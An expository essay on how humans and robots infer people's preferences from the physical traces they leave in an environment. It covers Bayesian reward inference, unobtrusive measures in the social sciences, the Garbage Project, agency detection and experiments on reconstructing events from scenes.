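# Inferring what others want from the traces they leave on a shared environment

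## From wants to actions to traces

People alter the places they live and work in, and an observer who arrives later can often infer what they wanted from the condition of the place alone. The standard example in artificial intelligence is a household robot that starts work in a room its owner, Alice, has been crossing for some time. A fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of the floor. Alice sends the robot to a door on the far side and forgets to mention the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the robot can still infer that it should not break the vase. Because the vase is intact, Alice has evidently been taking routes that avoid it, and people who do that repeatedly usually do it on purpose.

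*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a companion example. A robot can reach its goal along a paved path or over a pristine carpet. People must have been avoiding the carpet on purpose, so the robot should probably avoid it too.

Nobody moves in either scene, and in both the evidence is something that did not happen. A *trace* here is any lasting change that someone's action makes to an environment, including the informative absence of a change. *Observing Physical Traces*, a chapter on research methods, has a similar category of "missing traces", such as a glass that someone has wiped suspiciously clean of fingerprints. The *footprint* of one or more agents is all the traces they have left, and the *observed state* is the environment's condition when the observer first sees it.

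Many traces are things people have added. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) describe walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. A visitor immediately moves more carefully, though neither evolution nor experience is likely to have prepared anyone for that room. Someone must have stacked the cards, and they would hardly have taken the trouble unless they cared about the result.

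### The chain, forwards and backwards

Wants lead to actions, and actions leave traces. An observer works back from a trace to the actions that could have produced it, then to the wants that would make those actions sensible. The psychologists Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) reviewed how people do this. In their account, everyday knowledge of psychology (naive psychology) connects beliefs and desires to actions, and everyday knowledge of physics (naive physics) connects actions to physical outcomes.

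Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the example of a vacant receptionist's desk in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*. An observer can use the objects on it to infer what people did, and then what they wanted. The desk has a chewed pencil, a half-filled crossword and a mobile phone on it. Somebody chewed the pencil, perhaps out of restlessness. Somebody was doing a crossword during working hours, so there was little work to do or little wish to do it. The receptionist left without the phone, which people seldom do if they expect to be gone for long.

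Some features of a place are much stronger evidence of what people want than others. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, suggest judging a feature by the effort it took. Keeping a vase whole in a busy room takes effort, and few sets of wants would lead Alice to make that effort. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is poor evidence of her preferences. Reasoning from traces back to wants also misses wants that nobody had to act on. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, as Shah and colleagues point out, but an observer who looks only for the results of human effort will never learn this, because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do.

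Social scientists turned such evidence into a research method in the 1960s. Webb and three co-authors published *Unobtrusive Measures* in 1966 to protest research that relied on asking people questions. Respondents adjust what they show to fit what they think the researcher expects. Chapman and Wylie (2015), in *Material evidence*, summarise the remedy as combining several methods, including the study of physical traces that people leave inadvertently, which may reflect preferences they would rather not disclose or do not know they have.

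In machine learning, the idea dates from a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues. Designers who specify a robot's task tend to forget to mention what should stay as it is, because it is already how they like it. Shah and colleagues argued that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want", and presented an algorithm that uses this information, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. More recently, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) applied the idea to a robot that must put new objects away in a partly arranged room. The robot has no explicit instructions, so it relies on where things already are and on earlier observations of the user arranging things.

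### How this differs from watching or asking

Most methods for teaching machines what people want rely on evidence that a person produces in front of the machine, by demonstrating a task, picking the better of two recorded attempts, or scoring an attempt. Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a choice, and they treat the state of a room the same way. The person took one option from a set, and the learner infers which wants would make that option a good one.

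In a comparison, the person chooses between two options, and the learner knows both. In a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done, which the learner has to imagine, but the learner sees what she did. With an observed state, the learner sees only the result of her choices, and many different histories could have produced the same state. A complete film of Alice's movements would show the final state of the room and more, so the room alone can never be better evidence than the film. In practice the gap is smaller, since a demonstration may last a few minutes and a room can hold the results of years.

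The observed state also requires no extra work from Alice, because she produced it by living in the room. By contrast, Lindner and Shah mention an earlier method that needed 750 human comparisons to train a simulated cheetah to run forward.

Another difference is whether the person means to inform anyone. Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people purposefully communicate from information they leak. A teacher can choose an instructive example, whereas Alice is only trying to reach the door when she crosses her room. She doesn't slant her behaviour for an audience, but she also does nothing to make it easier to interpret.

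*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studies a case close to this border. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the drag also lengthens the arm's path and takes it away from the edge of the table, and the robot cannot tell which of these changes she cared about. The researchers therefore replay the same motion and let the person rearrange the objects until the motion is acceptable. In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop. None of their models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned a preference close to the true one when the corrections moved the laptop instead. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so it is unknown how well ordinary users would do. The moved laptop is a lasting change to the scene, but unlike an observer of traces, the robot does not have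 to infer who moved it or why.

### Turning the chain into arithmetic

The usual formal setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of acting over time that consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. In Alice's room, a state specifies where she stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is a step in some direction. Stepping onto the vase's square breaks the vase, and no action can repair it. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk from door to door.

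A *reward function* gives each state a number for how much the agent wants it. Shah and colleagues compute that number as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as how many vases are broken and whether Alice is at a particular door. The weights represent what Alice wants, so a negative weight on broken vases means that she dislikes breaking them. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from behaviour, usually observed demonstrations.

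That requires some assumption about how well people pursue what they want. If the observer assumed that Alice never errs, one clumsy step would rule out her true wants for good. Researchers therefore commonly model her as *Boltzmann-rational*: she picks better options with exponentially higher probability, but sometimes picks a worse one. If r(c) is the total reward that option c brings, the probability that she picks it is

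P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The number β stands for how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. At β = 1, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an option worth three units more about 20 times as likely. Options of equal worth are equally likely at any β.

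*Bayes' rule* then turns the reasoning round. Write s for the observed state and P(r) for the probability the observer gave to reward function r before looking. Afterwards it should be

P(r | s) = P(s | r) · P(r) / P(s).

The term P(s | r) is the probability of finding the room like this if r describes what Alice wants. The observer never saw her trajectory, so this term has to add up all the trajectories τ she might have taken:

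P(s | r) = Σ P(s | τ) · P(τ | r).

Lopez-Brau and colleagues use the same sum in their model of human reasoning, with goals in place of reward functions. They match the first link of the chain, P(τ | r), to the question "how do agents pursue goals?" and the second, P(s | τ), to "how do actions leave traces?"

### The vase in numbers

Suppose four equally short paths lead across the room, and one goes over the vase. The observer starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to be indifferent to the vase or to care about it.

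If she is indifferent, the four paths are worth the same to her and she takes each with probability 1/4. The vase survives one crossing with probability 0.75. If she chooses afresh each time, it survives ten crossings with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. If she cares, take the chance of survival as 1. After one crossing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she cares as

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.57,

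which is hardly more than a guess. After ten crossings it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.056), or about 0.95. The last column below repeats the calculation for an observer who began by thinking there was only one chance in ten that Alice cared.

| Crossings | Chance the vase survives if she is indifferent | Probability she cares, from even odds | Probability she cares, from one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
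| 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

A third possibility, that Alice wants the vase broken, is very unlikely even without a detailed calculation, because she has had ten chances to break it and it is still intact.

Setting the chance of survival at exactly 1 is a simplification, but it matters little if she cares a lot. Suppose breaking a vase reduces her reward by five units, with β = 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, she then steps on it about once in 450 crossings, and the answer after ten crossings is still 0.95. If breaking it reduces her reward by only one unit, she does so on about 11% of crossings, and a vase in her room survives ten of them with probability 0.31. The answer then falls to 0.85, because an intact vase is weaker evidence of a mild preference than of a strong one.

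If the vase instead stands in a corner that no sensible path passes, it survives with probability 1 whether or not Alice cares about it. The observer's odds therefore stay even by Bayes' rule, however many times she crosses the room. Shah and Krasheninnikov built a test room of this kind to show a limit of their method, which cannot infer whether Alice wanted to protect a vase from its survival if she was unlikely to break it anyway.

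### What every method must supply

Any method of inferring wants from the observed state, whether a person's hunch or an algorithm, needs a model of agents, a model of how actions leave traces, and a prior over wants, because the state alone does not determine what others want.

The model of agents covers which paths Alice would consider, how reliably she picks the better ones, and whether she decides anew each time. The last of these can greatly affect the inference. Suppose that an indifferent Alice chose one of the four paths on her first day and has kept to it out of habit. Her ten crossings then amount to one choice, the vase survives them with probability 0.75, and the probability that she cares stays at 0.57. An observer who mistook her habit for ten separate choices would report 0.95 from the same evidence.

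What an observer can infer from a trace depends on its model of how actions change the environment. In the example from Jeon and colleagues, feet mark the carpet, so an unmarked carpet is evidence that people kept off it. The room that Shah and colleagues describe also has carpets, but walking on them changes nothing. The robot would find the same final state whether Alice loved or hated carpets, so it can infer nothing about her view. Repairs can also remove evidence. If a housemate quietly replaces every broken vase overnight, an intact vase in the middle of the room is no stronger evidence than one in the corner. Shah and colleagues gave their robot full knowledge of how its small world works. They had to, because an observer that sees only a single state and lacks this knowledge can hardly tell whether people produced a feature of that state or it would have been there anyway.

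The two right-hand columns of the table differ only in the prior. After ten crossings, one observer is nearly certain that Alice cares, and the other puts the odds at about two to one. After twenty, their estimates are close, but only because both initially gave some probability to her caring. If an observer gives a want zero probability at the start, no state of the room can raise it.

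## How traces form, survive and are recognised

To learn about people from a carpet they have worn down, an observer has to know how carpets wear. Bayes' rule represents this knowledge as P(s | τ), the probability of state s given trajectory τ. Social scientists and archaeologists have for decades studied how actions produce traces, mostly without writing the relationship as a probability.

### Wear and deposits

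In *Unobtrusive Measures*, Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest sorted physical traces into erosion, where use wears material away, and accretion, where it leaves material behind. Their best-known example of erosion comes from Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, where staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks about every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the museum lasted for years. Comparing replacement rates gives a rough ranking of the exhibits by popularity without questioning visitors. For accretion, the book suggests counting the noseprints on the glass of a display case and using their height to get some idea of the visitors' ages.

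Wear on the floor tiles around an exhibit depends on footsteps, which are only loosely related to interest. The tiles by an exhibit next to the main entrance would wear out even if nobody stopped to look. A crowd that shuffles around for twenty minutes waiting for an egg to crack also does more damage than the same crowd walking past. That extra wear is partly what the researcher wants to measure, since people stay longer where they are interested. To separate it from the wear caused by passing traffic, the researcher has to know how many people would have crossed that floor anyway.

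A desire path is a track that people wear into grass by taking a route they prefer to the one planners paved, for instance straight from a car park to the nearest door. It's unusually good evidence of what walkers want because the option they rejected is still visible. They could have stayed on the pavement, but enough of them accepted muddy shoes to save some distance.

However, a path changes the choice for whoever comes next. Once the grass is flat, the shortcut is easier to see and more comfortable to walk on. If ten people choose the shortcut freely and ninety follow because the ground is already bare, the hundred crossings are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent choices would be. Alice's habit of repeating one route caused the same problem in the vase example, but here earlier walkers influence strangers by wearing down the ground.

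### Selective deposit and selective survival

Webb and his co-authors warned about two biases in evidence of this sort. Some people and some actions leave more behind than others (selective deposit), and some of what they leave lasts longer (selective survival). Suppose that people perform an action n times, that each performance leaves a trace with probability d, and that a trace survives until the observer arrives with probability v. The observer should then expect to find

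n × d × v

traces. Comparing two counts is a fair way to compare two people's behaviour only if d × v is the same for both. Say one household drinks 20 cans of beer a week and takes three quarters of the empties to a recycling centre, while another drinks eight and recycles none. The bins hold five cans and eight cans, and anyone going by the bins alone would name the wrong household as the heavier drinkers.

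Archaeologists call the causes of such distortions formation processes. *Toward the Identification of Formation Processes* (online 2017) divides them into cultural and natural processes, and surveys the properties of artefacts and deposits that help excavators identify which ones occurred. Cultural processes can destroy some evidence while creating new evidence of what people want. Someone who mops a kitchen floor removes the evidence of who walked across it in boots, but leaves evidence that somebody in the house wants a clean floor. Rain also removes footprints from a garden path, but an observer can't infer anyone's preferences from that.

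### What people say and what they throw away

The largest test comparing traces with people's own reports used household rubbish. The archaeologist William Rathje started the Garbage Project at the University of Arizona in 1973, and its workers sorted refuse from Tucson neighbourhoods where other researchers had interviewed residents. In one comparison, about 15% of the households interviewed said that they drank beer at home, and none reported drinking more than eight cans a week. In the same area, more than three quarters of households had beer containers in their rubbish, and 54% of households threw away more than eight cans a week. *From Tikal to Tucson*, a profile of Rathje's work, reports that the three census tracts reporting the least beer drinking also had the most discarded cans per household.

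Some of those cans may have come from guests, and beer that residents drank in bars left nothing in their bins, but neither seems likely to explain a gap of this size. The result for the three tracts is a comparison of neighbourhoods, so it does not establish that the households that denied drinking were the ones with the cans.

Reports about recycling were no more reliable. *Recycling* (McGuire, 1984) compared what 73 households said in interviews with how households disposed of newspapers and aluminium cans. Richer households reported more recycling, but the refuse showed similar disposal patterns at every income level. *Garbage project on recycling behavior* also found that reports of newspaper recycling rose with income but did not correlate with what people put in their bins. It concluded that money was the most powerful incentive to recycle.

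The evidence that someone recycles newspapers is their absence from the rubbish bin, which is harder to interpret than the presence of a beer can. A bin without newspapers could belong to a keen recycler or to someone who doesn't read them, so a researcher needs to know how many newspapers came into the house to tell the two apart.

In these cases, the contents of the bins show what people did more accurately than their own accounts. But inferring what people wanted from what they did can still go badly wrong, as the Garbage Project found during a beef shortage in 1973. Households wasted more beef than usual, even though it was scarce and expensive, and some threw away whole cuts. The researchers attributed this to people buying whatever they could get, including cuts they didn't know how to cook and quantities they didn't know how to store. An observer who concluded from a discarded steak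 that the household didn't like steak would have been wrong, because the household had wanted beef enough to stockpile it.

### Telling people's work from nature's

All of this assumes that the observer already knows that people made the trace. That is obvious for a beer can, but it was less obvious for the example Jara-Ettinger and Schachner use to introduce the problem, a vulture's wing bone found in a German cave in 2008. The bone had a V-shaped notch at one end and five evenly rounded holes and notches along it. Archaeologists took it to be a flute about 40,000 years old, and a replica played recognisable notes.

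People without such training also connect order with agents from a young age. George Newman and colleagues (2010) showed twelve-month-old infants a messy pile of red and blue blocks that ended up sorted by colour into two neat columns. The sorting appeared to be done by a ball, which had eyes in one version and no animate features in another. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Lopez-Brau's doctoral dissertation, *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (2023), reports that they looked longer when the plain ball appeared to have sorted the blocks, and showed no such preference when the ball had eyes. According to Yale Scientific, Newman first studied children aged four to six, then turned to infants to find out how early the expectation appears.

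These results fit two explanations. Infants may reason that a rolling ball cannot sort blocks by colour, or they may have learned to associate order with people by watching adults put toys away. If something inanimate could have produced the order, an observer who reasons about causes should stop inferring an agent, whereas one who relies on the learned association should continue to infer one.

Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, ran that test on 60 adults, using a cartoon staircase on which each step plays a note. Participants first watched a mallet strike the steps to learn which note each one played. A curtain then covered the scene, and they heard five notes. They were told that either a billiard ball, which could only roll down, or a character called Fred, who could move freely, had come out of a pipe at the top of the stairs. They judged which it was on a scale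 from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

One staircase had its notes in order, so a ball rolling down it would play a descending scale. The other had them jumbled. Every participant judged both, with these average answers:

| What participants heard | Staircase with notes in order | Staircase with notes jumbled |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |
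| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |

Participants took the same descending scale as evidence of the ball on one staircase and of Fred on the other. Even when a ball could not explain the sound, order did not make them more confident that it was Fred. On the orderly staircase, they were at least as confident of Fred after jumbled notes as after an ascending scale, although a separate group of 40 people had rated the scale as more orderly.

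Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. For an observed state s, the odds that an agent produced it are

P(agent | s) / P(nature | s) = [P(s | agent) / P(s | nature)] × [P(agent) / P(nature)].

A ball on the orderly staircase plays the descending scale every time. If Fred would play it one time in five, hearing it favours the ball over Fred by five to one. On the jumbled staircase the ball can never play the scale, so Fred is the only candidate. Order is a sign of an agent only where natural processes seldom produce it.

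The result in the bottom right-hand cell of the table is odd. The paper lists the jumbled tune as notes 1-3-4-2-5, but a ball rolling down the jumbled staircase would have played it backwards, as 5-2-4-3-1. Unless the listing contains a slip, participants credited the ball with a tune it could not have played, perhaps because a jumbled tune seemed to go with a jumbled staircase. The reversal for the descending scale doesn't depend on this, and it is the stronger result. A more serious limit is that participants knew the only two possible causes in advance. Someone who finds a ring of stones in a forest has to think of possible causes first, and may infer a person merely because no natural process comes to mind. Schachner and Kim suggest that people who do not fully understand natural selection see a designer in nature for this reason.

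Infants also allow for other causes when they reason about motion. When an inert object flies into view, ten- and twelve-month-olds expect to find an agent where it came from. They do not expect one if they have already seen the object move by itself.

### How far physics alone can go

If people infer an agent when nature is a poor explanation, a model of nature alone should predict their judgements. Lopez-Brau describes a test of this with 160 participants, who looked at pictures of one, two or three blocks inside a cardboard box. The blocks could have fallen in through a hole in the top, and a person could have reached in through an opening in the side. For each of 34 arrangements, participants judged how likely it was that a person had moved some or all of the blocks.

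The model drops simulated blocks through the hole 10,000 times, using the kind of physics software that video games run on. After each drop it pairs the simulated blocks with those in the picture in whichever way fits best, and computes a score L between 0 and 1 for how close they are. It is fairly tolerant of differences in position along the floor and hardly tolerates any difference in height, so a block on top of another never passes for one beside it. The average score stands in for the probability that physics alone would produce the scene:

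P(s | physics) ≈ (1/N) Σ L(s | ŝᵢ),

where ŝᵢ is the result of the i-th simulated drop and N is the number of drops. The lower this number, the more likely the model takes it to be that somebody intervened.

The model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at r = 0.86. People also considered how the blocks would have fallen. Different groups saw a tall or a short box and learned from a video that the blocks were heavy or light. When three blocks lay some way from the hole, people found a natural cause most plausible if the blocks were light and the box was tall, since a tall box would give them more room to bounce. When two blocks were stacked directly under the hole, people found a natural cause more plausible if the blocks were heavy. These effects were small, and most of the correlation probably comes from cruder differences between pictures, such as whether any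 blocks were stacked and how far they lay from the hole.

The model estimates P(s | nature) but leaves out P(s | agent), the probability that a person would arrange the blocks this way. That omission is acceptable in this box because someone reaching in could put the blocks more or less anywhere. The model would fail if the person wanted the scene to look natural. If a gardener arranges boulders to resemble a rockfall, physics explains the result quite well, and only an observer who knows something about gardeners, or about this garden, would suspect that someone had placed them.

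### Human error as a sign of people

People rarely achieve perfect order by hand. If someone cuts a grid of circles out of black paper with scissors, the circles come out slightly uneven, so a flawless grid suggests a stencil or a machine. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite evidence that people tend to think overly perfect objects came from a factory. Small mistakes may therefore be a better sign that something was made by hand than order alone.

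Lopez-Brau and three colleagues, who first reported this work in 2021, asked whether such mistakes attract attention. The dissertation describes two experiments with 200 people each. Half the participants in each experiment saw displays of seven or nine towers, each three blocks high, for three quarters of a second. They reported whether the display contained an odd one out, which could be either a misaligned tower among perfect ones or a perfect tower among misaligned ones. The researchers scored accuracy with d′, a measure that compares correct detections with false alarms and is zero for someone guessing.

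In the first experiment, half of the participants searched for towers. They were more accurate when the target was misaligned than when it was perfect (scoring 2.94 against 2.29), and faster (0.83 seconds against 0.90). The other half saw the same blocks pulled apart vertically so that they no longer formed towers, and their accuracy advantage for misaligned blocks was much smaller (1.16 against 0.90). The second experiment found similar results, with accuracy scores of 2.91 against 2.31 for towers and 1.09 against 0.85 for a different set of separated blocks.

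The experiments show that people find a crooked tower quickly, but not whether they do so because it looks handmade. The researchers take the finding as evidence that human attention favours the imperfections people leave behind. However, one irregular item among regular ones is generally easier to spot than the reverse, whatever the items are, and the separated blocks still produced some of the advantage. Those blocks were also much harder to search overall, which may have left less room for a difference to show. The "slight" errors included rotations of 15 to 35 degrees, which are fairly large, and nobody asked the participants whether a person had built the towers.

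### Actions that leave nothing behind

An observer who can predict what traces an action would leave can also learn from their absence. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that someone walked across a white floor in muddy boots, and a 0.9 probability that mud would still be visible if they had. A clean floor then lowers the probability that they crossed to 0.09. If they had a mop and would have removed the mud with probability 0.8, the clean floor lowers it only to 0.45, so the observer learns almost nothing.

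Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found in *What happened here?* that children readily reconstruct what someone did from indirect evidence. When the evidence was missing, the children considered how hard it would have been to conceal. A rule that associates certain objects with certain actions could not do this, because there was no object to associate. To interpret a clean floor, for example, a child has to imagine someone crossing it, the mud they would leave and the work of removing it.

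### What a room shows about its occupant

Most people would also claim to learn something about a person's character from seeing where they live. Sam Gosling and colleagues checked whether they really do, in *A Room With a Cue* (2002). Observers who had never met the occupants walked through 94 offices and 83 bedrooms and rated each occupant on five broad personality traits. The researchers then compared these ratings with a combination of what the occupants said about themselves and what people who knew them well said. The correlations were as follows, where 0 would mean no accuracy and 1 a perfect match:

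| Trait | Offices | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Observers judged openness, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination, most accurately. They relied on how distinctive a room was and how varied its books were, and both correlated with the trait. Offices seen without their occupants provided no useful evidence of agreeableness, probably because that trait is largely about how someone treats other people. Bedrooms were better evidence than offices for every trait except extraversion, perhaps because people have more control over their bedrooms. An employer may choose an office's furniture and even forbid posters.

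Gosling and colleagues distinguished two ways a room comes to reflect its occupant's personality. Occupants make identity claims when they display things on purpose, such as a framed degree that faces the visitor's chair or a photograph that faces their own. Their habits also leave behavioural residue, such as alphabetised records or a week's dirty cups. A displayed object is evidence of how the occupant wants to be seen, or wants to see themselves, and they can choose it with an audience in mind. Residue is harder to fake, because keeping up the traces of a habit one doesn't have takes continued effort. Many objects are both. A shelf of well-thumbed novels in the living room, for example, is on display and in use, and the accuracy figures do not separate the contributions of the two.

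An observer who judges someone's traits accurately won't necessarily know what that person wants. A trait is a tendency that holds across many situations, and the correlations measure how well observers rank occupants against each other. A want, in the sense of a reward function, concerns particular states of the world. An observer might correctly conclude from a desk covered in open books that its owner is curious and disorganised, but still not know whether she wants the books left open, which is what someone offering to tidy the desk needs to know. She may be halfway through comparing them, or she may have been meaning to put them away.

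People also reach these conclusions in different ways. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that people can call the owner of a messy room disorganised without working out any particular thing she did. This is often good enough for a broad trait, since almost any sequence of actions that leaves such a mess supports the same judgement. But whether she wants the open books left where they are depends on how they got there. If she laid them out side by side this morning, she probably wants them there, and if they have piled up one at a time over months, she probably doesn't mind where they go.

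## Reconstructing unseen actions from a static scene

To decide whether those books should stay open, an observer has to work out how they got there. Inferring the unseen actions that produced a trace is called *event reconstruction*. Lopez-Brau and colleagues modeled how people do this and tested the model on a room where someone has dropped cookie crumbs, a much simpler scene than a desk.

The room is a seven-by-seven grid seen from above. Three of its corners are possible goals, labelled A, B and C. It has up to three doors, and some versions have walls inside. Someone came in through a door, walked to one of the goals and dropped a small pile of crumbs on the way. The observer judges from the crumbs which door the person used and which goal they were heading for.

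### From crumbs to a door and a goal

Write d for the door, g for the goal and s for the scene. Bayes' rule gives

P(d, g | s) ∝ P(s | d, g) · P(d, g).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every pair of door and goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. To find P(s | d, g), the model uses the same sum over trajectories τ as in the vase example, with a door and a goal in place of the reward function:

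P(s | d, g) = Σ P(s | τ) · P(τ | d, g).

P(τ | d, g) describes how agents pursue goals. Each step carries a penalty of one unit, and the model treats people as Boltzmann-rational with β at about 6.7, so an option with one more unit of penalty is nearly 800 times less likely. Almost all the probability therefore goes to the shortest routes. There may be many of these, such as the 20 routes to a goal three squares across and three down. An ordinary planning program returns only one, so an observer who relied on it would wrongly count crumbs on the other 19 as evidence against that goal.

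In the model, the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the path, so P(s | τ) is one divided by the length of the path if the path crosses the crumbs, and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose a room has one door, and the person is equally likely to want any of three goals, A, B or C. Every efficient path to A takes 5 steps and crosses the crumbs. Efficient paths to C take 9 steps, and a person who takes one has a 50% chance of crossing the crumbs. No efficient path to B goes near them.

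| Goal | Share of paths crossing the crumbs | Chance of crumbs on that square, given such a path | Product | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/5 | 0.200 | 0.78 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.056 | 0.22 |

The probability for A is 0.200 / (0.200 + 0.056), or 0.78. With two doors, the observer would do the same for all six pairs, then add the probabilities of the pairs that share a goal.

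The length of the paths, as well as their direction, raises the probability of A. Someone who drops one pile on a nine-step walk has more places to drop it than someone on a shorter walk, so the pile is less likely to land on any particular square. This assumes that everyone drops exactly one pile, however far they walk. If people had a small, fixed chance of dropping crumbs at each step, a long walk would be almost as likely as a short one to leave a pile on a given square, and the probability of A would fall to about 0.67.

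The sum also works for traces that aren't physical. In an earlier version of the paper, Lopez-Brau and colleagues pointed out that people can infer what someone did from hearing that others blamed them for a failure. P(s | τ) would then describe how actions lead to blame.

### How people answered

In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 23 of these rooms and used sliders to rate how likely each goal was and, if there was more than one door, how likely each door was. Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose the rooms so that the crumbs sometimes made the answer clear, sometimes only ruled out one answer, and sometimes hardly helped. They also avoided rooms where simple tricks would always work, such as picking the goal nearest the crumbs or extending a line from the door through them.

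Participants' average answers correlated with the model's at r = 0.94, and their uncertainty roughly matched the model's from room to room. The researchers also fitted a regression to predict which goal participants favoured from surface features: the crumbs' distance from each goal, their average distance from the doors, and the number of doors. Although the regression was fitted to participants' own answers, its predictions correlated with them at only r = 0.49.

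That result makes it unlikely that people judged by nearness alone. They could still have used another shortcut, because none of the regression's features described whether the crumbs lay on the way from a door to a goal. A person could check this without imagining a path, by adding the distance from the door to the crumbs to the distance from the crumbs to the goal and seeing whether the total exceeds the direct distance from the door to the goal. This would show which goals are possible, but it wouldn't explain why people preferred one possible goal to another.

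In the second experiment, another 40 participants saw the same 23 rooms and clicked on the squares they thought the person had crossed. Lopez-Brau and colleagues compared their model with a random walker that never turned straight back on itself. On average, the participants' paths were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under the random walker. Almost any model of someone walking purposefully would beat a random walker by a wide margin, so this ratio is less impressive than it sounds.

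Comparing the drawings with the answers from the first experiment is more informative. For each room, the researchers calculated what proportion of the drawn paths started at each door and ended at each goal. These proportions correlated at r = 0.89 with the slider settings from the first experiment, which a different group of people had made. If everyone had drawn the single most likely path, all the drawings for a given room would have ended at the same goal. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that each person picked one path from a range of plausible ones, choosing likelier paths more often. However, the same pattern could arise if each person strongly favoured one path and different people favoured different paths.

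Some of the agreement also comes from the task, because participants could submit a drawing only if it began at a door, passed through the crumbs and ended at a goal. The results show that people can reconstruct a path when asked, and that their paths fit the judgements other people made using sliders, without drawing. They don't establish that the people using sliders were imagining paths.

In the third experiment, a further 40 people saw 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. One visitor is a good explanation if an efficient route passes both piles, but two are more likely if no sensible route would connect them. The model's answers correlated with people's at r = 0.76, and those of a surface-feature regression at 0.19. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 rooms, and the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from 0.43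 to 0.91. People differed from the model most in rooms where it gave one answer a higher probability, but not one close to certainty. Those rooms require comparing many one-person explanations with many two-person ones, which is hard to do in one's head.

An observer often already knows something about the person. To test how people use this knowledge, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed 160 more participants crosses marking the door or goal that the person had chosen on each of nine earlier visits. Participants' judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's, so people combined the person's habits with the crumbs much as the model did. In the worked example, suppose the person had gone to A twice, B once and C six times. If the observer uses those frequencies as the prior, the probability for A drops from 0.78 to about 0.55, so A is still the most likely, but only narrowly.

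### What a seven-by-seven grid leaves out

The instructions gave participants most of the model's assumptions. They explained that the person was equally likely to come through any door and would go directly to one of three goals. The experiments therefore test how well people reason from these assumptions. They provide little evidence about what people would assume in a real kitchen, where someone might wander, run two errands or come back for a forgotten cup.

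Occasional wandering wouldn't change the probabilities in the example much. Suppose one visitor in five takes a roundabout walk of 15 steps, which has a 0.3 chance of crossing the crumbs whatever the goal. The probability of B then rises from 0 to about 0.02, and that of A falls only to 0.76. A goal the observer hadn't considered, such as opening a window, would matter more, because the calculation would still divide all the probability among A, B and C.

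Participants also knew that a person had dropped the crumbs, so they didn't have to look for signs of an agent like those described in the previous section. Real crumbs might have come from a dog, or the person might have swept some of them up. A real scene also contains many more kinds of trace, such as Lopez-Brau and colleagues' example of a single bare apple tree in a row of trees full of ripe fruit.

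The model cannot handle the paper's own example of the receptionist's desk. To interpret the chewed pencil, it would need an account of how anxiety makes people more likely to chew things and what chewing does to a pencil. In the grid, it only has to assume that people take short routes to their destinations.

The goals are abstract squares too, so knowing that someone went to A reveals almost nothing about what they like. If the corners held a desk, an exercise bike and a television, the same crumbs would reveal more. Even then, one walk to the television would be evidence of what the person wanted that afternoon, but only weak evidence of what they want in general. A reward function for the whole room would also have to cover preferences that the walk gives no evidence about, such as whether the person minds crumbs on the floor.

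It is unclear how much of this reasoning people do deliberately. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe evidence that some reconstruction happens in perception itself. When a picture of a whole cookie changes abruptly to one with a bite missing, people tend to see the change as gradual, as if they had watched the bite happen. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner also suggest that once people have worked out what an object in a certain place means, such as a coat on a chair, they can store the answer and skip the reasoning next time.

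Knowledge about agents and about the physical world may be of little use to an animal that can't combine the two. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators and respond differently to each. Yet, as Lopez-Brau and colleagues note, they fail to infer from a python's distinctive track that a python is in the nearby bush, even when they have previously seen a python leave such a track.

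### What open drawers reveal about knowledge

Lopez-Brau and colleagues also describe a burglary in which thieves took only a valuable object from a closet but left drawers and cabinets open throughout the house. An observer who assumes only that people move efficiently can infer that the thieves went around opening things. To explain why, the observer has to consider what the thieves knew. They evidently knew that the object was in the house but not where it was.

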